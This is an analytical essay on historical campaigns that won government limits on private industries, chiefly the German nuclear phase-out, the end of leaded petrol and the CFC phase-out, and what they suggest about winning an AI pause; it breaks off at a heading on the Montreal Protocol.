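# Campaigns That Won State Limits on Private Industries, and What They Suggest for an AI Pause

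## Why AI pause campaigns look beyond nuclear protest

An AI pause is a government-enforced halt to training or releasing AI systems more capable than today's, lasting until stated conditions are met. Campaigners for a pause often compare AI with nuclear weapons, because both grew out of a young field of science and both, in the campaigners' view, could cause a catastrophe. The comparison is less useful as a guide to politics, because anti-nuclear movements opposed weapons that governments owned, whereas private companies build advanced AI.

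In 1989, a movement in Soviet Kazakhstan began protesting against nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk. According to *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), the protesters forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests they had planned for that year, and the site closed two years later. Sweden's government dropped its own weapons programme in 1968, and the American Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s pressed a president who commanded the arsenal. These campaigns were not easy, but a government that changed its mind could stop by its own decision.

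A government can close an industry it does not own, but the owners can lobby before the decision and sue after it. Germany's nuclear power stations are an example. A 2010 law extending the plants' working lives offered energy companies around €73 billion in extra profit. After the Fukushima meltdown in 2011 and mass protests, the government reversed the extension, and several companies sued for compensation, including Vattenfall, which sought €4.7 billion. The phase-out still went ahead and ended in April 2023.

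AI resembles the reactors more than the warheads because it is built mostly by companies. They produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. A small and shrinking number of organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The state plays a larger role in China, where government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz, but the builders there are still mostly firms with products to sell.

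Under a pause, a company could go on selling its current chatbot but could not train or release a stronger one. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that this makes a pause easier to win than many past limits, since nobody loses a familiar product and few companies or workers have reason to fight it. It seems right that people would keep the products they know, although investors have presumably paid for future models as well as present ones. It is doubtful that having few opponents would make a pause easier to win, because a handful of companies with a lot at stake is usually harder to beat than a large group with less at stake.

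### Kinds of limit, and who may set them

A ban forbids a product or activity. A phase-out is a ban that takes effect in scheduled steps, so that makers and buyers have time to change over. A moratorium is a temporary stop, imposed by law or by refusing permits, that may become permanent. Marketing rules restrict how firms promote a product but still allow its sale. Liability makes firms pay when injured people win in court, without restricting sale or promotion, so it influences firms through the costs they expect.

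An AI pause would be a moratorium, but Harrison accepted every kind of limit as a possible precedent, reasoning that governments could also restrain AI in many ways, from a treaty to making developers liable for accidents. This gives more cases to learn from, although a rule about advertising is weak evidence that a government would halt an industry's main activity.

The level of government that acts also matters. Preemption means that a higher level bars lower levels from making their own, usually stricter, rules. A national law can set a floor, above which states and cities may go further, or a ceiling, which cancels whatever they have already passed. A ceiling can undo years of work for a movement that has won in several states. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, a 1998 essay on American environmental law, Melnick notes that firms operating in many states may prefer one national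 rule to fifty different ones, while smaller firms may prefer to deal with the states. A large company that asks for national regulation may therefore want to protect the public, avoid state rules, or both.

### Why a few firms can outweigh a large public

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by who pays for it and who benefits. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's 1980 book, lists the four combinations:

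- Wide costs and wide benefits produce "majoritarian" politics.
- Narrow costs and narrow benefits produce "interest group" politics, a contest between organised sides.
- Wide costs and narrow benefits produce "client" politics. Subsidies for sugar growers are an example.
- Narrow costs and wide benefits produce "entrepreneurial" politics. Many pollution rules belong here, and so would an AI pause.

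Industry starts ahead in the last of these, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and would be worth $30 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $9 billion, and the companies would lose $5 billion. But each company has a billion dollars at stake and can pay for lobbyists, while hardly anyone will give up a week's work to campaign for a $30 benefit, especially when the rule would equally protect people who didn't campaign. The economist Mancur Olson described this free-rider problem in 1965.

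A popular measure can still fail when an organised lobby opposes it. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a draft textbook chapter on interest groups, gives the example of stronger background checks on buyers at American gun shows. About 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favour them, but Congress has voted them down several times because the gun lobby has money, members and a clear programme. PauseAI cites polls in which almost 70% of people support a pause, but the gun case suggests that this level of support does not guarantee one.

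Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because someone has to organise on the public's behalf. Melnick's example is Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. Organising consumers themselves would have been nearly impossible, so Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer. Reporters spread the labels, and rival candidates used them at elections. After he had done this a few times, the threat alone swayed some legislators.

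A corporate scandal can also help build support for regulation. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee described surveys of nearly 70,000 people, with experiments in six countries. People who read a real news story about a corporate scandal became more willing to see companies regulated. To Lee's surprise, stories about individual victims usually didn't raise support any more than plain accounts of what the company had done. The experiments measured only opinion, so the evidence that scandals lead to laws comes from case histories. In one, Republican resistance to the Dodd-Frank banking law collapsed within days of a 2010 Senate hearing on Goldman Sachs's emails. Eight years later, the first Trump administration exempted more banks from parts of the law, and Culpepper regards such weakening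 as normal.

Opponents can also wait for the public to lose interest, and the textbook chapter advises them to ask for more study until it does. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, trace that tactic through the fights over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and find the same language in a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill. A call for evidence can be sincere, but they object when the standard of proof is so high that it also blocks the rules that would produce the evidence.

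Campaigners sometimes find allies inside business. Political scientists call these coalitions "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that favor closing bars on Sundays, Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers because their legal competitors shut for the day. Wansley (2015) recommends seeking such allies where powerful interests block a rule. Melnick thinks the bootleggers are usually the junior partners, and warns that a firm may profit from a rule without having brought it about.

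DeLong reports an objection to Wilson's scheme from the law professor Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. The objection seems especially awkward for AI, where people disagree about whether the main benefit of a pause, averting a catastrophe, is real. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* adds that politics largely determines who bears the costs, and so focuses instead on which side has organised. Wilson himself did not believe that any single explanation could cover regulation.

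### Telling whether a campaign made the difference

A campaign that demanded a limit and then got it may have caused it, hastened it or merely been there. The quantity to estimate is the counterfactual effect:

effect = P(limit, given the campaign) − P(limit, without the campaign)

Harrison's comparison is an early attempt to estimate the effect of protest for AI campaigners. Protest here includes open letters and public advocacy. Harrison spent roughly two to five hours on each of six technologies and gave the effect as a range. A range of 5–25 means that protest raised the chance of the outcome by between 5 and 25 percentage points.

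| Outcome | Who ran the technology | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx geoengineering test cancelled | University | 30–60 |
| SPICE geoengineering test cancelled | Universities | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons, 1990s | State | 5–15 |
| Sweden drops its weapons programme, 1960s | State | 1–15 |
| Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | State | 20–40 |
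| Arms treaties that followed | States | 5–15 |
| Stricter UK emissions policy, 2019 | Mostly companies | 40–70 |
| German nuclear power phase-out, 2011–2023 | Companies | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | Companies | 5–25 |
| Stricter world rules on CFCs from 1990 | Companies | 1–10 |
| Europe's halt on new GM crops, late 1990s | Companies | 30–50 |

(CFCs are the ozone-destroying gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators; GM crops are genetically modified.)

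Two geoengineering tests, meant to prepare for cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper air, illustrate the reasoning behind such ranges. Harvard's advisory committee put SCoPEx on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Indigenous Saami Council published a letter against it. The SPICE team postponed its test hours before a similar letter appeared, partly because it expected opposition, but its lead scientist later blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. Timing and testimony both support protest as the cause in the first case but only partly in the second, so the second range is lower.

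Harrison at first defined the effect of protest as 100% minus the chance that the limit would have come about without it. A reader, Jobst Heitzig, spotted the mistake, and Harrison changed the definition. If a ban had a 40% chance without protest, the old definition credits protest with the other 60 points, which assumes that protest made the ban certain. But a ban can pass without having been certain to. If protest raised the chance from 40% to 50%, its effect was 10 points. If protest didn't change the chance, its effect was zero, and the ban could still have passed. The old definition therefore gives the most that protest could have contributed.

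The table's estimates are no lower for private industries than for state arsenals, which is encouraging for pause campaigners. They are weak evidence, though, because the ranges are Harrison's own judgement, with no calculation behind them. Harrison disclosed having taken part in AI protests, and asked specialists to correct the case histories. The GM figure is somewhat better supported, because Harrison also wrote a separate, longer study of that campaign.

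The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Harrison looked for technologies that somebody had restrained and where protest might have helped, so every case is a win. Even if each winning movement had a dramatic accident to point to, that would tell campaigners little unless they also knew how many movements had an accident and lost. The sociologist Paul Burstein avoided this problem by drawing a random sample of proposals before the US Congress in 1989–90, as *Assessing the Lay of the Land* recounts. Most of them failed, and no particular tactic predicted success well. Some real victories also probably go uncounted because, as another of Harrison's readers remarked, a technology that protesters stopped early tends to look, years later, as if it had never had a future.

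In another comment, Mikhail Samin doubted that the cases carry over to AI. Samin argued that none of those industries could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and none looked so important to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that firms' actual spending matters more than what they could spend, and that some Swedish politicians had thought the bomb vital to national security, but granted that AI may matter more strategically. The gap has probably widened since that exchange in 2023 and 2024. Quartz puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion. People were also already using CFCs, GM crops and nuclear weapons before anyone restricted them, while an AI pause has to come before the systems it is meant to prevent. Only the limits on geoengineering tests came that early, and those tests had little funding.

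### Five questions for every case

Rough percentages cannot show which conditions a win depended on. The same five questions, put to failures as well as successes, get closer.

1. How visible was the harm? The discovery of the ozone hole and the Fukushima meltdown gave campaigners something to point at. Europe's opponents of GM crops won without a comparable disaster, so visible harm helps but may not be necessary.
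2. Was there a substitute, meaning another product or process that did the same job at a cost buyers and makers would bear? Harrison saw no obvious one for frontier AI models.
3. What did the firms stand to lose or gain? A rule tends to raise prices across a market by the same amount while raising each firm's costs by a different amount. As Melnick explains, a firm whose costs rise by less than the price makes money from the rule and may come to defend it.
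4. Which authority could act? Harrison thinks it helped GM campaigners that national governments made the decisions in Europe, some of them with Green parties in the coalition. Preemption can take the decision away from the authority most willing to act.
5. Could production move away? PauseAI argues that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough to begin with, because other countries are far behind. By March 2026, Quartz reports, the best American model led its closest Chinese rival by 2.7 percentage points.

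## Leaded petrol, 1924–2021

Leaded petrol did visible harm within two years of going on sale, yet the industry kept selling it for decades. The additive, tetraethyl lead, stops engine "knock", the rattle of fuel burning too fast in the cylinder, and so allows more powerful engines. Researchers at General Motors discovered this in the early 1920s, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. A new company, the Ethyl Corporation, marketed it under a name that left out the word "lead".

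In late October 1924, five workers died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that processed the lead additive. Another 35 of the plant's 49 men fell seriously ill, some with hallucinations, and newspapers wrote of "looney gas". Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, describe what followed. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel. The day after the fifth death, the federal Bureau of Mines announced that exhaust from leaded petrol posed no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the Bureau's study, and a contract gave Ethyl the right to approve whatever the Bureau published. Scientists at Harvard and Yale attacked the report, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, called a conference. Ethyl suspended sales the same month.

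### Kehoe's rule

According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), the Surgeon General opened the meeting by admitting that no federal law let his service restrict the additive, even if it proved harmful. Much therefore depended on what Ethyl would agree to. Robert Kehoe, a doctor working for the industry, promised that Ethyl would stop distribution "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual hazard. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful material because of opinions. But Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year, and said that someone must first prove it harmless.

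Kehoe's position, which the historian Alan Loeb named the Kehoe rule, suited Ethyl whether or not the exhaust was harmful. According to Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Ethyl had been right to sell if the exhaust was harmless, and if it was harmful, slow poisoning would take decades to prove, while the company profited and the public bore the damage. Nobody could enforce the promise to stop, either.

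The conference led to an expert committee, which spent seven months comparing 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to fund further research. The Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice and left the research to the industry. Sales of leaded petrol resumed in 1926.

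The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his work and paid all but one dollar of his annual salary. He wrote that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. The lack of other sources may have mattered more than any bias in individual studies, because the rule required data and for forty years hardly anyone but the industry collected it.

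Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. He also held that the body came to excrete as much lead as it absorbed, and that young children were not poisoned below 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, pointed out that everyone Kehoe had tested already lived amid industrial lead, so their levels were typical but not natural. Patterson estimated that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount, and that city air held about 2,000 times as much lead as pre-industrial air. At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe still testified that the situation was "in no sense urgent".

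The officials who later wrote the American limits thought Patterson might well be right, but they did not base their case on his work. They found it hard to relate his figures to specific amounts of lead in petrol, and they feared that the industry, which had long attacked his studies, might discredit them in court and get the rule overturned. Still, he had shown that "normal" lead levels were not necessarily safe, and his paper prompted a large programme of investigation, as a friend of Kehoe's in the Public Health Service had complained it would.

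### The American phase-down

Congress supplied the missing legal power in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if its exhaust products "will endanger" public health or if they damage a device that controls emissions. The Act also led to tighter exhaust standards, which carmakers planned to meet with catalytic converters. Lead ruins converters, so in January 1973 the EPA ordered petrol stations to offer fuel with at most 0.05 grams of lead a gallon, when leaded petrol held up to 4 grams.

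That rule protected the converters in new cars. A separate health rule, meant to cut the lead that older cars burned, was much harder to pass. Bridbord and Hanson drafted it as young EPA employees and later described the experience in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). A lobbyist offered Hanson a better-paid job. The federal health department opposed the rule, partly because its experts thought lead paint was the real danger. Opponents also argued that leaded petrol would disappear anyway as people replaced their cars with ones that had converters.

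The EPA first proposed the health rule in February 1972 and was still considering it 20 months later, when the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked a court to make the agency decide. On 28 October 1973 the court gave it 30 days. An Arab oil embargo had just begun, and senior officials were telling the rule's drafters that removing lead was politically impossible. The EPA still issued the rule, which would lower the average lead content of all petrol to 0.5 grams a gallon over five years. A later NRDC suit forced the agency to set a national limit for lead in air, which became attainable mainly because of the cuts to lead in petrol.

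### What "will endanger" means

Ethyl and other companies sued. Two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the health rule, but the full court restored it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The companies disputed whether the amounts of lead people breathed and swallowed from exhaust endangered anyone. They did not dispute that lead is toxic at high doses, that people can absorb it from the air, or that cars emitted about 90% of airborne lead.

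Ethyl argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright replied that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Another part of the Act covered pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, which implies actual harm, so Wright inferred that Congress meant "will endanger" to require less. The EPA needed to find only a "significant risk of harm".

Ethyl's fallback was that the harm must at least be probable. The court rejected any fixed threshold and adopted a sliding scale, on which a worse harm justifies acting on a smaller chance. It gave no formula, but a crude version would be:

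danger = probability of harm × severity of harm

By this measure, a 5% chance of poisoning a million people is as serious as a 50% chance of poisoning 100,000.

The court also relaxed the demand for proof when a law is meant to prevent harm and the science is unsettled. In such cases, the agency may reason from trends, incomplete data and suspected connections, without proving each step from cause to effect. It may not act on "hunches or wild guesses", and judges check that its reasoning is rational but need not agree with it.

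Ethyl wanted the court to consider lead from exhaust separately from lead in food and paint. Wright answered with the example of a person who has 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from food and another 30 from air. Neither amount alone would be dangerous, but the combined 60 would be. If regulators had to judge each source in isolation, they could hardly restrict any of them.

The ruling came close to reversing Kehoe's rule, but its reach was limited. It interpreted wording that Congress had chosen, and it allowed the EPA to act without requiring it to. The judges also noted that the agency had ordered a gradual reduction, not an immediate ban. For an AI pause, the sliding scale would help campaigners who fear a catastrophe, because the more severe the harm, the lower the probability they must show. However, they would first need a statute with similar wording, and the lead dispute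 was only about the dose of a known poison.

The Act also required the EPA to find that an additive's likely replacement would not be as dangerous before banning the additive outright. Refiners eventually favoured MTBE, which by the end of the 1990s had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater (McGarity, *MTBE*, 2019).

### The evidence behind the last cuts

In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of milk teeth from schoolchildren near Boston. Teeth store lead for years, while blood mainly shows recent exposure. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning, but the 58 with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than 100 children with little lead, and their teachers rated them more distractible. The industry tried to discredit Needleman, but later research supported the finding.

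Using a national health survey, Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average blood lead had dropped by 37% between 1976 and 1980, in step with the amount of lead that refiners used in petrol. Less lead in food and paint contributed, but Bridbord and Hanson regard petrol as the main cause. They add that before the phase-down, scientists could not have detected harm at today's lower levels, because almost no American child had so little lead in their blood. Kehoe had demanded proof that could be gathered only after lead was limited. Casper and colleagues see the same problem in some calls for evidence about AI.

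In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered loosening the limits on lead in petrol. Analysts at the EPA, including Joel Schwartz, argued for tightening them instead. In a 1985 cost-benefit analysis, they estimated that cutting the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.1 would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and yield benefits of about $7.8 billion. About $5.9 billion of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, the least settled part of the science. Without it, the benefits, such as lower spending on children's medical care and car maintenance, were still about three times the costs. The EPA adopted the 0.1-gram limit from January 1986, and a full ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

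Tradable credits made the cuts cheaper. From late 1982, a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference:

credits in grams = (limit − lead used per gallon) × gallons of leaded petrol

Under a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, a modern refinery that made 100 million gallons at 0.9 grams earned 20 million grams of credits. An older refinery could buy those credits and make 100 million gallons at 1.3 grams. Total lead was the same as if both had met the limit, but the refinery that could cut lead more cheaply made the reduction. From 1985 refiners could also cut early, save the credits and use them until the end of 1987. Trading gave weaker refineries more time and let stronger ones earn money from a limit they might otherwise have fought.

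### Campaigners and carmakers

Catalytic converters would probably have ended leaded petrol in the United States without a health campaign. From 1975 most new cars needed unleaded fuel, and General Motors no longer profited from the additive, having sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. But drivers replace cars slowly, and unleaded petrol took about ten years to reach half of American consumption. The health rule made lead fall faster during those years, which mattered greatly for children growing up beside busy roads.

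It is harder to say how much of that the NRDC caused. The EPA had already drafted the rule, but the court order forced a decision when delay might well have killed it, and Bridbord and Hanson give the NRDC major credit. They also credit friendly officials, especially John Sawhill at the White House budget office, without whom they think the rule might never have appeared. Campaigning also partly created the carmakers' need for unleaded fuel, since the exhaust standards came from a law that Congress passed as the environmental movement was growing.

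### Britain's mass campaign

In Britain a mass campaign pressed for unleaded petrol before any law required catalytic converters. The government decided in 1981 to cut lead from 0.40 grams a litre to 0.15 by the end of 1985, and planned no further cuts. The Campaign for Lead-free Air (CLEAR), which began in early 1982, demanded petrol with no lead. It brought together mothers' groups, trade unions, environmental health officers and five political parties, and polls put public support at around 90%.

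In mid-March 1983 a minister acknowledged messages "inspired by the CLEAR campaign" but kept to the 0.15-gram limit, according to Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament. Five weeks later the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent advisory body, recommended removing lead altogether, and the government agreed the same day. The Commission was worried about the narrow margin of safety, though it had not found proof of harm at ordinary levels. The average Briton's blood held about a quarter of the lead at which signs of poisoning sometimes appear. The Commission knew of no other toxin so widespread that reached even a tenth of the equivalent level.

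The opposition called this a U-turn, and one MP said it vindicated CLEAR. The debate of 18 April also contains other explanations (Hansard, 1983). The environment secretary, Tom King, said that attitudes had changed markedly in two years and that refiners no longer expected to need as much new investment. Some carmakers already built cars for unleaded fuel to sell in America, and Germany's motor industry was reportedly asking its government to go lead-free. The Commission had also chosen to study lead after a consultation in 1981, before CLEAR began. CLEAR probably hastened the decision by some years, mainly by making the Commission's advice very hard to refuse, but the European car trade was already moving towards unleaded petrol.

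The commitment took longer to carry out than to win. A European directive barred member states from setting a lead limit below 0.15 grams per litre, an example of preemption working as a ceiling. Britain therefore had to persuade other member states to change the directive, which they did in 1985. Leaded petrol remained on general sale in Britain until the end of 1999.

### The last countries

In 2002, according to *The Fuels Campaign* by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), 117 countries still used leaded petrol, and some of them bought additive that its makers could no longer sell at home. UNEP formed a partnership that year to help governments switch to unleaded. Unlike the NRDC and CLEAR, it had the oil industry's support from the start. *The global end of leaded petrol* (2021), by the oil industry association Ipieca, lists Ipieca as a founding member. By 2002 refiners had been making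 petrol without lead for decades. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006. Service stations in Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021.

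## Aerosol sprays, DuPont and the CFC phase-out, 1974–1996

Researchers at General Motors, which also developed leaded petrol, discovered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s. CFCs made a good coolant for refrigerators because they were neither flammable nor poisonous. Manufacturers later used them to blow foam, clean electronic circuits and push hairspray and deodorant out of cans. By the mid-1970s, the chemical company DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

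In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, published a theory of what happens to the gases after use. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, and the chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

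The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, gives it up to a free oxygen atom, and can then start again. One chlorine atom could destroy about 10,000 ozone molecules this way, according to Resources, a magazine on environmental policy. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer. Molina and Rowland estimated that continued CFC releases would destroy 7–13% of the layer. Any loss was still too small to detect, since even in 1976 scientists put it at about 0.5%, while ozone levels varied naturally by up to 5% either way.

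### The boycott of spray cans

Molina and Rowland took their findings to the press with help from the NRDC, which had sued the EPA over leaded petrol. They called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays for cosmetics and convenience, and warned that a 10% loss of ozone could cause 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues describe the industry's response as vicious in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). CFC makers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

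DuPont asked for two or three years to settle the science and pledged to stop production if "credible research" showed a significant threat. Kehoe had made a similar promise about lead in 1925. But industry never controlled ozone research as it had controlled lead research. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005), an account by the treaty's chief American negotiator, reports that companies contributed several million dollars, while government agencies, especially NASA, initially paid for most of the work.

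The companies that filled spray cans had less reason to defend CFCs than the companies that made them. On 17 June 1975 Sam Johnson, head of Johnson Wax, announced that his company had removed CFCs from its production lines. It explained the decision in full-page advertisements and planned labels saying that its cans held no fluorocarbons "claimed to harm the ozone layer". SC Johnson's own history, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, presents the decision as a matter of principle. The firm gave up some business, including a leading position in British antiperspirants. It also found that propane and isobutane were among the cheapest substitutes, and saved millions of dollars.

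Gillette and other large brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon and the cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor banned CFC sprays. New York required warning labels, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills.

In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences broadly confirmed the theory but advised against hurrying. If releases continued at the 1973 rate, it expected an eventual ozone loss of about 7%, with a possible range of 2–20%. It calculated that waiting from 1977 to 1979 to halve CFC use would change the amount of ozone at any later date by at most one-sixth of 1%.

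Federal agencies began announcing restrictions within a month anyway. The Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on CFCs in hairsprays and deodorants. In November the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) granted an NRDC petition against household sprays. The EPA could act under the new Toxic Substances Control Act. DuPont had helped draft the act that year because its chairman, Irving Shapiro, thought fighting every environmental law was bad strategy.

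The agencies issued the final order in March 1978. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October 1978, and fillers had to stop putting them in cans two months later. Shipments between states ended in April 1979. Asthma inhalers and some other essential sprays were exempt.

### How far the market moved first

Spray makers had already given up much of their CFC use before the ban began. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) puts releases from sprays at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of roughly 40%. World use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year until 1974. If releases from American sprays had grown at that rate, they would have reached about 750 million pounds in 1977, so the campaign may have reduced them by more than 40%.

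The fall may have had other causes. The 1974–75 recession may have reduced sales. Much of the fall in 1977 came after the agencies had announced their plans, so some companies were probably just preparing for the ban. CPSC noted in 1977 that CFC-free products were also cheaper, typically by 8 to 19 cents each.

None of these explanations fits the first year of the decline very well. Resources attributed a 15% fall in world CFC use between 1974 and 1975 to bad publicity. The whole fall occurred in the United States, although the recession hit Europe too. Other propellants were presumably already cheaper before the controversy, so their price explains why companies could switch easily but not why so many switched then.

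Sprays were an unusually good target. Non-essential sprays, such as hairsprays and deodorants, accounted for over half of the world's CFC releases, while home refrigerators accounted for less than 1%, so campaigners could attack the largest source without asking anyone to give up a refrigerator. By 1977, between half and two-thirds of American spray cans already did without CFCs. Among the alternatives, hydrocarbons such as propane burn easily, compressed gases lose pressure as a can empties, and pumps produce a coarser mist, but most people could put up with a slightly worse hairspray. The EPA expected the ban to cost the aerosol industry $169–267 million a year for four years, and to save consumers $58–240 million a year.

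Europe offers a rough comparison with the United States. Its governments had access to the same science, and European companies had to sell CFC-free sprays in the United States after the ban. Sweden restricted CFC sprays, but most of western Europe went on using them, so evidence and a cheap substitute were evidently not enough. The United States differed in other ways, including weaker ties between officials and chemical companies, so the campaign does not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that the campaign's effect on the American ban was nearer the top of Harrison's range of 5–25 percentage points than the bottom.

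### DuPont changes sides

The ban weakened the campaign because public interest faded once CFCs had disappeared from spray cans, although refrigerators, air conditioners and foam still used them. The ban also hurt DuPont's business. American producers had too many factories and could not raise their prices in real terms for more than a decade. By one estimate they lost 20% of the world market, while Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for sprays.

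In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the limits to other uses. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users that grew to about 500 companies. By 1983 new limits looked unlikely, because the National Academy had cut its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4% and the Reagan administration did not want more rules. DuPont dropped its research on substitutes, on which it had spent some $70 million in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its chemists had identified several candidates, but these were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

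In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring to about 40% below its 1960s level. No model had predicted this. Benedick explains that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without visibly affecting ozone, then crossed an unknown threshold. Satellites had missed the collapse because their software rejected such low readings as errors. Scientists did not yet know whether CFCs were the cause, but the "ozone hole" alarmed people far more than a forecast of gradual decline. In 1986, 79 European and American environmental groups demanded a complete phase-out within ten years, and schoolchildren confronted McDonald's over its foam packaging.

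That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, combined standard atmospheric models with the latest figures on growing CFC production. Almost every scenario showed significant ozone loss. Steed and the Alliance's director also believed that strict American rules were sure to come unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the Alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont followed. Opponents of a treaty had lost their most useful ally. When some Reagan officials tried to weaken the American position in 1987, arguing among other things that people could wear hats and sunglasses, American industry stayed out of the dispute.

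Maxwell and Briscoe explain why limits made commercial sense for DuPont. It had little to lose, because it earned low margins on the two main CFCs and gave large customers heavy discounts. CFCs made up only 2% of its revenue in 1987. Some AI companies have also asked for limits, but OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from AI.

DuPont also hoped to profit from the replacements. It expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and making them required complex chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep most competitors out. Customers could afford the higher price because a refrigerator needs so little coolant. If a refrigerator holds half a kilogram of a CFC that costs $1.50 a kilogram, a substitute at ten times the price would add less than $7 to its cost. But no manufacturer had a reason to pay even that while CFCs were available, so DuPont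 needed governments to create the market.

European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, finds no sign of one and concludes that the research really had stopped until 1986. DuPont's lead came from its work in the 1970s and its ability to outspend its rivals. Some observers also suspected that expiring patents had influenced the decision, but DuPont officials denied this.

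Finally, DuPont feared stricter rules that applied only in the United States. It had already lost ground to European companies after the spray ban. A treaty would restrict those companies too, and was likely to be milder than US rules. The EPA and environmental groups wanted CFCs gone within a decade, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. DuPont eventually supported a treaty that halved production, provided the terms gave European producers no advantage.

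The evidence grew stronger soon after governments signed that treaty in September 1987. Measurements over Antarctica linked the ozone hole to chlorine. In March 1988 NASA's Ozone Trends Panel, of which McFarland was the only industry member, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

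A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had in effect chosen its direction in 1986. They also report that a vice-president wanted to announce the phase-out before a rival could take the credit. Falkner thinks the 1988 decision mattered more than their account suggests. The panel's findings did not require a particular policy, and DuPont could have defended the existing treaty as a reasonable compromise, as most CFC users did. Once the largest producer had endorsed a complete phase-out, other companies found it much harder to call one impossible.

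DuPont had helped to start a system of regulation, but it could not keep that system from extending to its substitutes for CFCs. It planned to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, which still contain chlorine but do less damage to ozone. Environmental groups attacked HCFCs too, and in 1990 Congress voted for an eventual ban on the most common one. DuPont was also developing HFCs, which contain no chlorine but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down HFCs as well.

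### How the Montreal Protocol works

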